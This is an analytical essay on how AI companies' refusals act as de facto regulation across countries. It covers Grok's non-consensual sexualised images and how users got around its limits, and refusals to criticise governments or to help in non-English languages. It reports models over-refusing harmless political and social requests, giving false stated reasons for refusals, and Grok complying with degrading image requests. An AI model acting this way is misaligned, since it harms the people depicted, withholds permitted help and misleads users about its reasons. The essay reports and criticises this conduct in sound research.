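The editing rule probably does more for private individuals. An image model may be able to draw a famous actress from her name, but it needs a photo to produce a likeness of an unknown student in Dhaka. The generation rule matters more to politicians, journalists and performers. Where no law forbids such pictures, the statement lets an X user ask Grok for an image of a woman politician in her underwear. Neither rule covers the website or app, so a user there could still upload the student's photo.

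X did not list the countries where it considered the images illegal, and they are harder to identify than its statement implies. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual "intimate" images made with AI, but lawyers usually read "intimate" to mean nudity, so a bikini picture may count as legal there. Malaysia acted against content it described as "indecent, grossly offensive, or otherwise harmful", and someone at the company must decide whether a given swimsuit qualifies. Under the generation rule, national law sets the standard, but xAI's staff interpret it, and users cannot look up their interpretation.

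Geoblocking is also easy to evade. Cyber Daily pointed out that people routinely use VPNs, which make them appear to be in another country. Someone in a country that doesn't ban such images can also make one of a person who lives in a country that does.

### Whether the limits worked

The restrictions changed what Grok's public account posted, but they left large gaps elsewhere. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January the account was mostly ignoring requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Indian outlet MediaNama found that the account still undressed women in some cases and that the limits varied between paying users, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*.

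Free users could get around the paywall. On 15 January, the Associated Press confirmed that they could still edit images with a button on X, on the Grok website and in the app. A free account based in California also produced pictures of people in bikinis. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes another reporter's test, in which Grok removed his clothes from his own photos in the app, on the website and in the chatbot inside X. He didn't need an account to use the website.

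Reuters ran the most systematic test, which the Irish Examiner published as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 17 of those cases, the reporters had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%). Both sets of prompts were small, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything between them.

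Reuters gave ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama identical or nearly identical requests, and all three declined every one. ChatGPT's usage policy also bans non-consensual intimate content everywhere. A woman in a country with no law on such images was therefore better protected against someone using ChatGPT than against someone using Grok.

Reuters tested from the United States and Britain, and the Associated Press from a Californian account, so their tests can't show how well the geoblock worked in Indonesia or Malaysia. They do show that a user's location often mattered less than which product they used. A user refused by the public account could open the app instead, and X did not promise in its statement that the app would refuse.

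In June, a WIRED investigation found sexualised deepfakes of well-known women still on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the links that WIRED had found.

### How Indonesia and Malaysia reopened access

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, 12 days after imposing it. Officials had met X's representatives two days earlier, and X then confirmed it had put the required safeguards in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator said it would keep monitoring Grok and deal firmly with violations of Malaysian law. Daily Tribune (2026) noted that the regulator did not say what the safeguards were.

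Indonesia followed on 1 February, lifting its block after about three weeks. X had written to the communications minister promising stronger technical safeguards, restricted access to certain features, tighter internal enforcement and a procedure for responding to incidents. The ministry called the reopening conditional and threatened to block Grok again if it found violations, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. ANTARA's summary of the promises includes no deadlines or measurable targets.

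Both governments had shown they could block Grok, but reopening it safely required testing the website, the app and the chatbot inside X, in Malay and Indonesian as well as English, and repeating the tests whenever xAI changed the model. Malaysia based its decision to restore access on X's explanations and what its regulator called "initial confirmation". In the week after Malaysia reopened access, Reuters was still getting sexualised images from Grok, though it was using accounts in other countries.

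### Slower cases in richer countries

Governments with much larger regulators did not settle the matter in 2026 either. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to order a block. But its investigation was still open when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) on 14 October. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints and had not issued even a provisional finding.

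British law also had a gap. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Online Safety Act covers services where users interact with one another, search engines and pornography providers. A private conversation with a chatbot may not fall into any of these categories, so Ofcom could investigate Grok's images on X but not those from the standalone service (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

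The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to X in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the law scholar Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as low risk. On 3 December, the day after the EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images began to apply, Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided and questioned whether Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce the ones it had.

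In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia calls the January statement itself "false, deceptive or misleading", in part because users could still make the images in the app and on the website. It is asking for US$2,500 for each wilful violation, in a case to which no Indonesian or Malaysian user is a party. xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok, that it adjusts its safeguards as abusers change tactics and that it has itself sued several users. If Virginia wins, breaking a promise of limits may cost the company more than making no promise would have.

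### Teen limits that crossed borders

Developers have responded differently to American lawsuits over teenagers. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with one of them. Other families sued later. In October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. The announced ban covered the whole platform, including teenagers outside the United States. The app's minimum age already varied by region, at 16 in the EU and 13 elsewhere.

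In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The following month, the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT users generally, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and turn off features such as voice and image generation. In January 2026 it began to roll out age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from the account's details and behaviour. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get stricter defaults on subjects such as sexual role play, graphic violence and self-harm, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age, for example with a selfie. OpenAI announced the rollout for consumer plans worldwide, with the EU to follow some weeks later because of regional requirements. The most regulated region was therefore due to get this safeguard last, whereas Grok's geoblock applied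 only where the law forbade the images.

Besides the lawsuits, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had passed a law requiring chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. All of this pressure was American, but neither company limited its response to the United States.

The effect of such safeguards depends heavily on whether they are on by default. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds on Instagram had kept its default restrictions for teenagers. Those users needed a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so the figure does not show how many would have kept them by choice. Tools that parents must find and switch on reach far fewer families. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's supervision tools, when the app had roughly 20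 million teenage users in the United States.

Those figures come from social media, but ChatGPT's users seem to behave similarly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported in August 2025 that fewer than 1% of free users had used the company's slower "reasoning" models on a given day. After OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning by itself, the share rose to 7%. Publicity around the launch may explain part of the rise. Still, if so few people choose a setting that gives better answers, OpenAI's parental controls will probably protect fewer teenagers than its age prediction, at least where the prediction is accurate.

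### Missing law as permission

The best argument for blocking images only where they are illegal is that countries disagree about decency. A picture of a person in a swimsuit is ordinary advertising in one country and may be an offence in another, and xAI has no obvious right to settle the question for both. If a parliament has debated such pictures and chosen to allow them, a company that blocks them anyway overrides that choice. Musk called the campaign against Grok's images an "excuse for censorship", according to *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

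But most legislatures without a law against these images did not choose to go without one. Image editing on this scale was only weeks old when X wrote its rule, and a legislature that needs years to pass a data protection act had no chance to take a position. Even Britain, which had a recent online safety law and a well-staffed regulator, had not covered a standalone chatbot. X's generation rule makes no distinction between a parliament that considered the question and one that never reached it, and in both cases the person in the picture is harmed.

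A worldwide limit avoids this problem, but it applies one country's priorities everywhere. No government in Kenya or Bangladesh asked Character.AI to end open-ended chats for 17-year-olds. The ban removes harmless storytelling along with dangerous conversations, and it reflects what American juries might award at least as much as any evidence about teenagers in Nairobi. Adults without an identity document or a good camera will also find it harder to correct a mistaken age check. Bhatti's objection to European rules, that people elsewhere had no say in them, applies equally to rules that result from American litigation.

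The case for a worldwide limit is stronger for Grok's images than for teenagers' chats. The people whom an image rule protects never agreed to use Grok and often have no account, so no setting or parental control could help them. The rule would mainly restrict users who want sexualised pictures of other people, along with some who want to edit photos of themselves. Three of Grok's largest competitors already refuse such requests, which suggests that a developer can do so without serious harm to its business. A limit on teenagers' chats takes the service away from the same people it protects, and families and governments can reasonably disagree about whether the protection is worth that loss.

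By the five tests, X's generation rule regulates nothing in a country without a relevant law, because it forbids nothing there. The editing rule comes closer, since it is public, it applies everywhere, and refusals enforce it. It falls short on reach, because the company offered the same service in an app that the rule did not mention. The refusals Reuters received from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama did more to govern conduct, at least for people who use only those products.

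Blocking images only where they are illegal also lets any government change what a model does in its territory by passing a law. This helps countries that ban sexualised deepfakes, but a government that bans insults to its president could ask for the same treatment. A company that has promised to follow local law on sexualised images would need some other principle to refuse.

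## Refusals to criticise governments

Several governments ban insults to their rulers, and some AI models apply those bans to users in other countries. In March 2026, researchers connecting from Australia asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a protest flyer criticising the king of Thailand. The model refused on the grounds that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which prohibit insulting a monarch. Thailand enforces such a law, but it does not apply in Australia. X, by contrast, had promised to block some of Grok's images only where they were illegal.

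The request was one of thousands in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study the Oversight Board published in July 2026. The Board is a panel of 20 experts that makes binding decisions on what Facebook, Instagram and Threads may show. Meta owns those services and funds the Board through a trust that Meta does not control. Meta had no role in the study, which included one of its models.

### Seven requests about ten places

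The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no laws against it or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, it picked four targets of criticism: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

The researchers then sent seven requests about each target to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests were for criticism, written as a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing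 such violence. The researchers repeated each request five times because a model can respond differently to the same words. Of the 14,000 attempts, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

The study also counted responses that dodged the task as refusals, such as a flyer that praised its target, a limerick that mentioned nothing bad about it, or an opinion that gave both sides equal space without reaching a yes or no. The Board used 1,090 responses labelled by human experts to build an automatic classifier for each of the seven requests. On 390 other responses, the classifiers matched the human reviewers' decisions 97% of the time, and their errors showed no bias towards any model or country.

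### Which models refused, and about whom

Across flyers and limericks combined, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. With only ten places to compare, the uncertainty range is wide, from 2.75 to 27 times.

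The averages conceal large differences between models, as the rates for eight of the ten show.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

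One of Google's two models refused nothing, while the other, from the same generation, refused almost a third of requests about restrictive places. This difference is hard to reconcile with a company-wide decision to respect other countries' insult laws. Claude Opus 4 refused often in general, rejecting 47.5% of requests even about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US. Nearly every model that refused anything refused more requests for flyers than for limericks.

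Restrictive laws do not fully predict which governments the models avoided criticising. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 45% for China. The New Humanitarian reported that China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia had the four highest rates. Taiwan came fifth, ahead of Turkey, although Taiwan protects free speech and Turkey prosecutes people for criticising the authorities. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other places with permissive laws. Taiwanese law cannot explain this difference. Taiwan's dispute with China might explain it, but the Board did not test this.

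The inconsistency is clearest in the requests for flyers about named leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, but none against the king of Cambodia. With five attempts per leader, a difference of one or two flyers could be chance, but a difference of five is very unlikely to be.

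### Why a model's stated reason is poor evidence

Models often justified a refusal with a general rule that they had not followed elsewhere and that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Erdoğan and said of its rule, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It had written every flyer requested against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro described itself as a neutral assistant that does not attack world leaders when it refused a flyer against Xi, though it wrote flyers against five leaders of permissive countries.

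When a model explains why it refused to criticise a government, it generates the explanation in the same way as the rest of its answer, by producing text that fits the conversation. It does not look up a record of the training that made the refusal likely. Writing about criticism of the Thai king often mentions the lèse-majesté law, so a model may cite that law even if something else caused the refusal. Researchers learn more about the cause by changing one detail of the request, such as the country, and seeing whether the model still refuses.

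The false explanations make these refusals harder to challenge than a clause in a usage policy. Suppose a group in Nairobi asks a model for a flyer for a protest about Saudi Arabia's treatment of Kenyan workers. If the model declines and cites a policy against criticising any leader, the group has no reason to suspect that the model would have written the same flyer about Trump. Testimony Akinkunmi, a compliance specialist quoted in ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern*, observed that in most African countries the working rules on AI often come from a company's terms of service, written in California or Stockholm. The group would not find this rule in the company's terms.

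An unwritten pattern of refusals fails the first test of de facto regulation, which requires a stated rule. It also lacks the required reach, because the group could switch to Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash. But people often use a model through another company's app without knowing which model it is. For example, a charity's writing tool built on Claude Sonnet 4 could pass on the model's refusals without the charity noticing.

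### Opinions about the same governments

The models refused 41% of requests for opinions, whether the place was permissive or restrictive. Here, the developer's general approach seems to matter more than the country. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused to give political opinions especially often. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, while Google has not announced a comparable effort for Gemini. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost never refused.

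When models did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of permissive places. They were also more likely to find no good reasons to protest against the governments of restrictive ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but they depended heavily on a few models that gave opinions readily. The Board found no significant difference in answers about whether a government had done a good job.

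Advising people neither to support a government nor to protest against it makes sense if the advice reflects caution about the dangers of protesting. The model's accompanying reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57% of the 232 responses advising against protest in restrictive places, compared with 12% of the 145 such responses for permissive places. This reasoning is no more reliable than the stated reasons for refusals as an explanation of what caused the answers, but it is at least consistent with their pattern. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, and usually raised human rights concerns.

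The DeepSeek models' answers on China look more like approval than refusal. DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable opinion in all 60 of its answers about Chinese authorities, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. Only 2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers about Turkey were favourable, so it does not favour governments in general.

### English requests from Australia

The Board sent every request in English, from an Australian internet address, through the programming interfaces that businesses use to build on models. It therefore did not measure what someone in Bangkok sees when typing in Thai to a consumer chatbot, which might refuse more often or less often. Consumer apps add their own instructions and filters, whereas the researchers switched off the cloud providers' filters and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly.

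This design suited the Board's main purpose of finding out whether restrictions affect people outside the countries that impose them. It does not show how the same models treat Cambodians asking about their own government. The sample also included no country in Africa or South Asia. Developers change their models often, so the rates describe how particular versions behaved in March 2026.

In *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, Tang (2026) reported that the Associated Press asked several AI companies for a response and received no immediate replies. The Board could not determine the causes from the outside and asked companies to disclose any government requests that affect their models.

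### State media in the training data

One possible cause is the text from which models learn. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public training dataset for articles that the Chinese state had written or selected. About 3.1 million of the dataset's Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with such articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Most of the matching documents did not come from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still leave most of them in the dataset.

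The researchers then tested whether this material changes a model's answers. They trained Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta, further on news scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar events had a weaker effect. In a separate test, people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time.

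The last part of the *Nature* study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. In countries with less press freedom, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. The Board made its requests in English, so it may have missed something that local users experience. The correlation could have other causes, though the experiment with Llama 2 makes an effect of state media more plausible. Smaller languages may be especially exposed to such an effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a dataset of state media articles, found that state media accounted for 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

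However, Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not how often models refused. If a pro-government bias learned from state media had caused the refusals in the Board's study, the models would probably also have recommended supporting restrictive governments, but on average they did the opposite. Training data could still have contributed to the refusals. A model trained on many reports of people going to prison for insulting the Thai king may have learned to treat any such insult as dangerous or illegal, but neither study tested that explanation.

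### Safety training and deliberate limits

Developers also train models to decline requests that could hurt someone, and a protest flyer about an authoritarian government resembles such a request. Several refusals included a warning that the flyer could put people at risk. This training can also lead a model to treat political speech as harmful when no particular country, and therefore no foreign law, is involved. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on the safety of models in longer conversations, reproduces an exchange in which a model listed common criticisms of political leaders and then classed such criticisms among "illegal or harmful activities". A single exchange does not show how often this happens.

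A third possibility is that companies limit political criticism on purpose. Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* found that market conditions and technical constraints could not fully explain why Chinese models behaved differently from others. It concluded that state intervention may play a role, but did not establish that intervention caused the difference. Companies elsewhere may also worry about angering governments. Akinkunmi pointed to Nigeria's seven-month ban on Twitter in 2021 as a reason for platforms to be careful with political content.

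*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether the country named in a request affects refusals. It uses 72 political requests for help with lawful, non-violent activities. Each has three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, for 216 in all. Only the names of the cities and the government differ between versions, so the activity itself cannot explain a difference in refusals.

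Four models from Chinese developers refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% about the foreign democracy and 28.5% about the invented place. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked the same thing about Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels. Four models from American developers refused far less often, but they too refused more requests about China (22.9%) than about the foreign democracy (none).

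The models also refused requests for help with organising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of organising requests and 32.6% of opinions. The difference was smaller for the American models, which refused 15.0% and 0.5%. Even when the request supported the government, the Chinese models refused 53.7% of organising requests and 23.6% of opinions. The Board found the same tendency when it compared flyers with limericks. Earlier research similarly found that Chinese censors often tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

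Liu and colleagues also tested whether the Chinese models could distinguish organising from criticism by asking them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. The three models that completed the task correctly classified plain criticism as non-organising 95.2% of the time. Yet the Chinese models refused 42% of requests for plain criticism of a government. They may have learned an overly cautious version of the state's rules, perhaps because developers have more to fear from a forbidden answer than from an unnecessary refusal.

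These experiments cannot separate the effects of training data, safety training and deliberate limits, but they make some explanations less likely. Chinese law does not directly explain why American models were more reluctant about China, nor does it fully explain DeepSeek's refusals in the Board's study. China was one of five restrictive places, so if DeepSeek-R1 had refused every flyer and limerick about China and none about the other four, its refusal rate would have been 20%, not 30%. For the American models, over-cautious safety training seems the most likely main cause, because it fits both their reluctance to help with organising and their warnings about risk. Deliberate limits are more plausible for Chinese models asked about China.

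### A study that reported no difference between countries

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, November 2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that refusals "do not differ across countries". The study tested seven models with 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. For the other half, an AI model took questions that are sensitive in China and rewrote them to suit China and five other countries.

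Their own comparison does not fit that conclusion well. The models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and complied most often with those about the United States and France. The ranking of the models stayed fairly constant across countries, so a model that refused a lot for one country also refused a lot for the others. This is compatible with every model being more cautious about China.

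The prompts may also have hidden part of any country effect. Yadav and colleagues started with censored material and made the sensitive point as explicit as possible, so a model might refuse because of the content, whichever country it concerned. Similarly, models refused 94% of the Board's requests about violence for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. The country could have a larger effect on how models answer a request for an ordinary protest flyer. Rewriting the prompts for each country also changed more than the country's name, so the comparison is less precise than the one by Liu and colleagues.

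The earlier study's rewritten prompts also did not cover Thailand, Cambodia or Saudi Arabia, where the Board found some of its highest refusal rates. Most of the study's seven models were older ones available for download, and two were very small. Its country comparison counted only complete refusals, whereas the Board also counted evasive answers. The Board's result is therefore better evidence about requests for ordinary political criticism, although the earlier study is a warning that results depend on the wording and the model.

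### Wrong answers about Senegal's election

During elections, a confident wrong answer can do more harm than a refusal. *Bots Do Lie* (2025), a joint study by AfricTivistes and Democracy Reporting International, tested chatbots' answers about Senegal's parliamentary elections of 17 November 2024. In April 2025, the study put 14 questions in French and Wolof to Copilot, Gemini, Claude and two versions of ChatGPT, and judged whether the answers were accurate, consistent and complete.

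None of the chatbots took account of recent political developments in Senegal, even though the elections had taken place five months earlier. Some gave false information with great confidence, so voters who got an answer could not rely on it being correct. The published summary does not report how often the chatbots refused to answer, so the test cannot show whether the companies restricted election answers in Senegal.

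Part of the problem may be a shortage of training material. Faith Mpara, a technology policy specialist, told ITWeb Africa that there is far less online content about Ethiopia's Tigray conflict or Nigeria's #EndSARS protests than about comparable Western events. Mpara also warned that safety rules based on Western ideas of harm could lead models to treat legitimate African political debate as incitement or disinformation. A developer would make this second problem worse if it responded to errors by having its models refuse all political questions.

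Developers could reduce both risks by treating factual questions about voting differently from requests for political criticism. If a chatbot cannot confirm a polling date in Senegal, it can refer the voter to the election authorities instead of guessing. That referral would be inappropriate for a voter who wants help writing a leaflet that criticises the governing party.

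## Unequal refusals in English, Swahili and Indian languages

A developer's usage policy applies in every language, so a Kenyan who writes to ChatGPT in Swahili accepts the same terms as one who writes in English. But developers enforce much of the policy by training models to refuse requests, and a model may refuse a request in one language and fulfil it in another. The third test of de facto regulation is that a sanction follows a breach. A rule that a model enforces only in English fails that test for people who use other languages.

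A model can fail speakers of a language by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. A total count of refusals doesn't distinguish between these failures, so the most useful studies separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### How a refusal can depend on English wording

The examples and human judgments that developers use to train refusals are mostly in English, and so is most of the testing. The model learns to refuse when a request has features that were common in the examples. The refusal should carry over to Swahili if those features are part of the request's meaning and the model represents meaning similarly across languages, but it may not if they are particular English words.

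Developers also train models on far less text in some languages than in others. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages used for training, has about 3,400 times as much English as Swahili. More than 100 million people speak Swahili. A model that handles a language poorly may misread requests, and so fail to recognize a harmful one or refuse a harmless one.

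These two causes should produce different errors. Refusals that depend on English wording should be rarer in other languages, whether the request is harmful or not. Poor command of a language can lead a model to answer more harmful requests and also refuse more harmless ones.

### GPT-5.2's refusals in English

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a direct comparison of model responses in English and Swahili. They wrote 50 sentence openings, such as "A [group] is known for", and filled in groups defined by race, religion, age, disability and five other characteristics. This produced 4,900 English prompts, which they machine-translated into Swahili. They asked GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete every sentence in both languages.

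GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Of the refused prompts, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini refused no prompts in either language.

These refusals were errors because the prompts did not ask for anything harmful. A model can complete a sentence about a Black or Jewish person without a stereotype, and GPT-5.2 completed most of the sentences about race. By refusing the rest, it treated the mere mention of some groups as dangerous. The paper gives "refusal rates" of 17.8% for "Black person" and 11.8% for "Asian person", but these percentages match 30 and 20 of the 169 refusals, so they are probably each group's share of all refusals. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 sentences about a "Black person", or 60%.

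Swahili users avoided these mistaken refusals, but the answers they got were not necessarily better. An AI judge found stereotypes in 51.2% of GPT-5.2's Swahili responses about race and 39.2% of its English ones. The English refusals may account for much of this difference. The published statistics imply that both rates are based on about 600 prompts, including those the model refused, and a refusal is unlikely to count as a stereotype. Without the refusals, the English rate would be about 47%.

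Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 was probably responding to English words rather than to the meaning of the prompts. They could not inspect GPT-5.2's internals, so they examined those of Qwen-2.5-3B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Its predictions for the English and Swahili versions of a prompt diverged gradually during processing, not just at the end, when it produces words. This suggests that Qwen-2.5-3B represents social groups partly separately in each language, though a larger model might do so less.

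The Swahili translations had errors, including a wrong word for "Sikh". Such errors could have affected the difference in refusals, because a model cannot react to a group's name if the translation has garbled it. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too confident in maintaining that translation quality could not have affected the difference. But bad translations are unlikely to explain why none of the 4,900 Swahili prompts led to a refusal.

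There is some evidence of the same pattern in other languages. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine mostly small or older models the legitimate task of rewriting hate speech without the abuse. The models refused or added moral lectures in about 3% to 32% of English cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Rates were lower in most of the other five languages and lowest in Chinese, although political requests in Chinese can follow a very different pattern. The study used different hate speech for each language, so differences between the texts may explain part of the variation.

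### IndicSafe's 12 languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, March 2026) covered 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Punjabi and Urdu. A team wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health. Native speakers translated them, for a total of 6,000 prompts, and ten models answered each one. GPT-4o then sorted the 60,000 responses into four categories. The results for six of the models show how widely they varied.

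| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini have similar safe rates, but GPT-4o mini gave unsafe answers about eight times as often, so the "safe" column is easy to misread on its own. GPT-4o, which graded the answers, was told to count factual errors as unsafe, so the two smallest models may have done badly partly because they are weak in these languages.

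Each language's set included 125 harmless prompts, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Mistral-7B v0.2, an old, small model, refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi. Llama 4, which is newer and larger, refused 23.2% in Telugu. Qwen1.5-7B had its highest rate, 33.6%, in Hindi, so the problem was not limited to languages with little online text.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all 12 languages. This measure is strict, because a single different label counts as disagreement. The categories also overlap. GPT-4o could label a polite refusal of a harmful request as either "safe" or "refusal", so some of the inconsistency probably comes from the labelling rather than the models.

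### Stricter in Kannada, or more lenient

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the gap in refusals between languages does not always run in the same direction. The researchers gave four models 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They mainly wanted to know whether models behave differently when told that they are taking a safety test. In the condition meant to resemble ordinary use, they told each model only that it was a helpful assistant. The difference between English and Kannada was especially large.

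| Model | Harmful refused, English | Harmful refused, Kannada | Harmless refused, English | Harmless refused, Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9% | 93.0% | 1.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 63.8% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9% | 65.8% | 2.5% | 11.1% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 77.9% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Gemma refused more prompts in Kannada than in English, both harmful and harmless. Qwen3 refused fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones in Kannada, so its Kannada users had less protection and less help than its English users. These differences don't show in the average refusal rate for harmful prompts across all four models, which was about 78% in English and 75% in the five Indian languages.

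Sarvam-M, a Mistral model adapted for Indian languages, refused harmful prompts most consistently, at rates between 76.9% and 82.4% in all six languages. Training in those languages may have helped, but Garg and colleagues did not test the original Mistral model, so they cannot show that it did.

All four models refused more harmless prompts in every Indian language than in English, the reverse of GPT-5.2's behaviour in Swahili. Dependence on English wording cannot explain this, but poor command of the languages might. The judge counted any answer with no substantive help as a refusal, so some refusals may have been failed attempts to answer. The Telugu figures are the least reliable. A native speaker who checked 320 of the judge's Telugu labels disagreed with 68 of them, and in every case thought the model had complied.

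*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a test by government AI institutes, including Kenya's, found smaller gaps on average. It covered two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, and human reviewers judged whether each response was acceptable. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10–15%. But in Swahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. On privacy, results were worse in English than in other languages, about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other.

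The reviewers noticed that models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful answer, including in Swahili and Telugu. An AI judge often accepted such responses because of the warning. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 15.0% of responses in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Most research on refusals across languages relies on AI judges, so any small differences it finds between languages deserve little weight.

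### What developers publish about newer models

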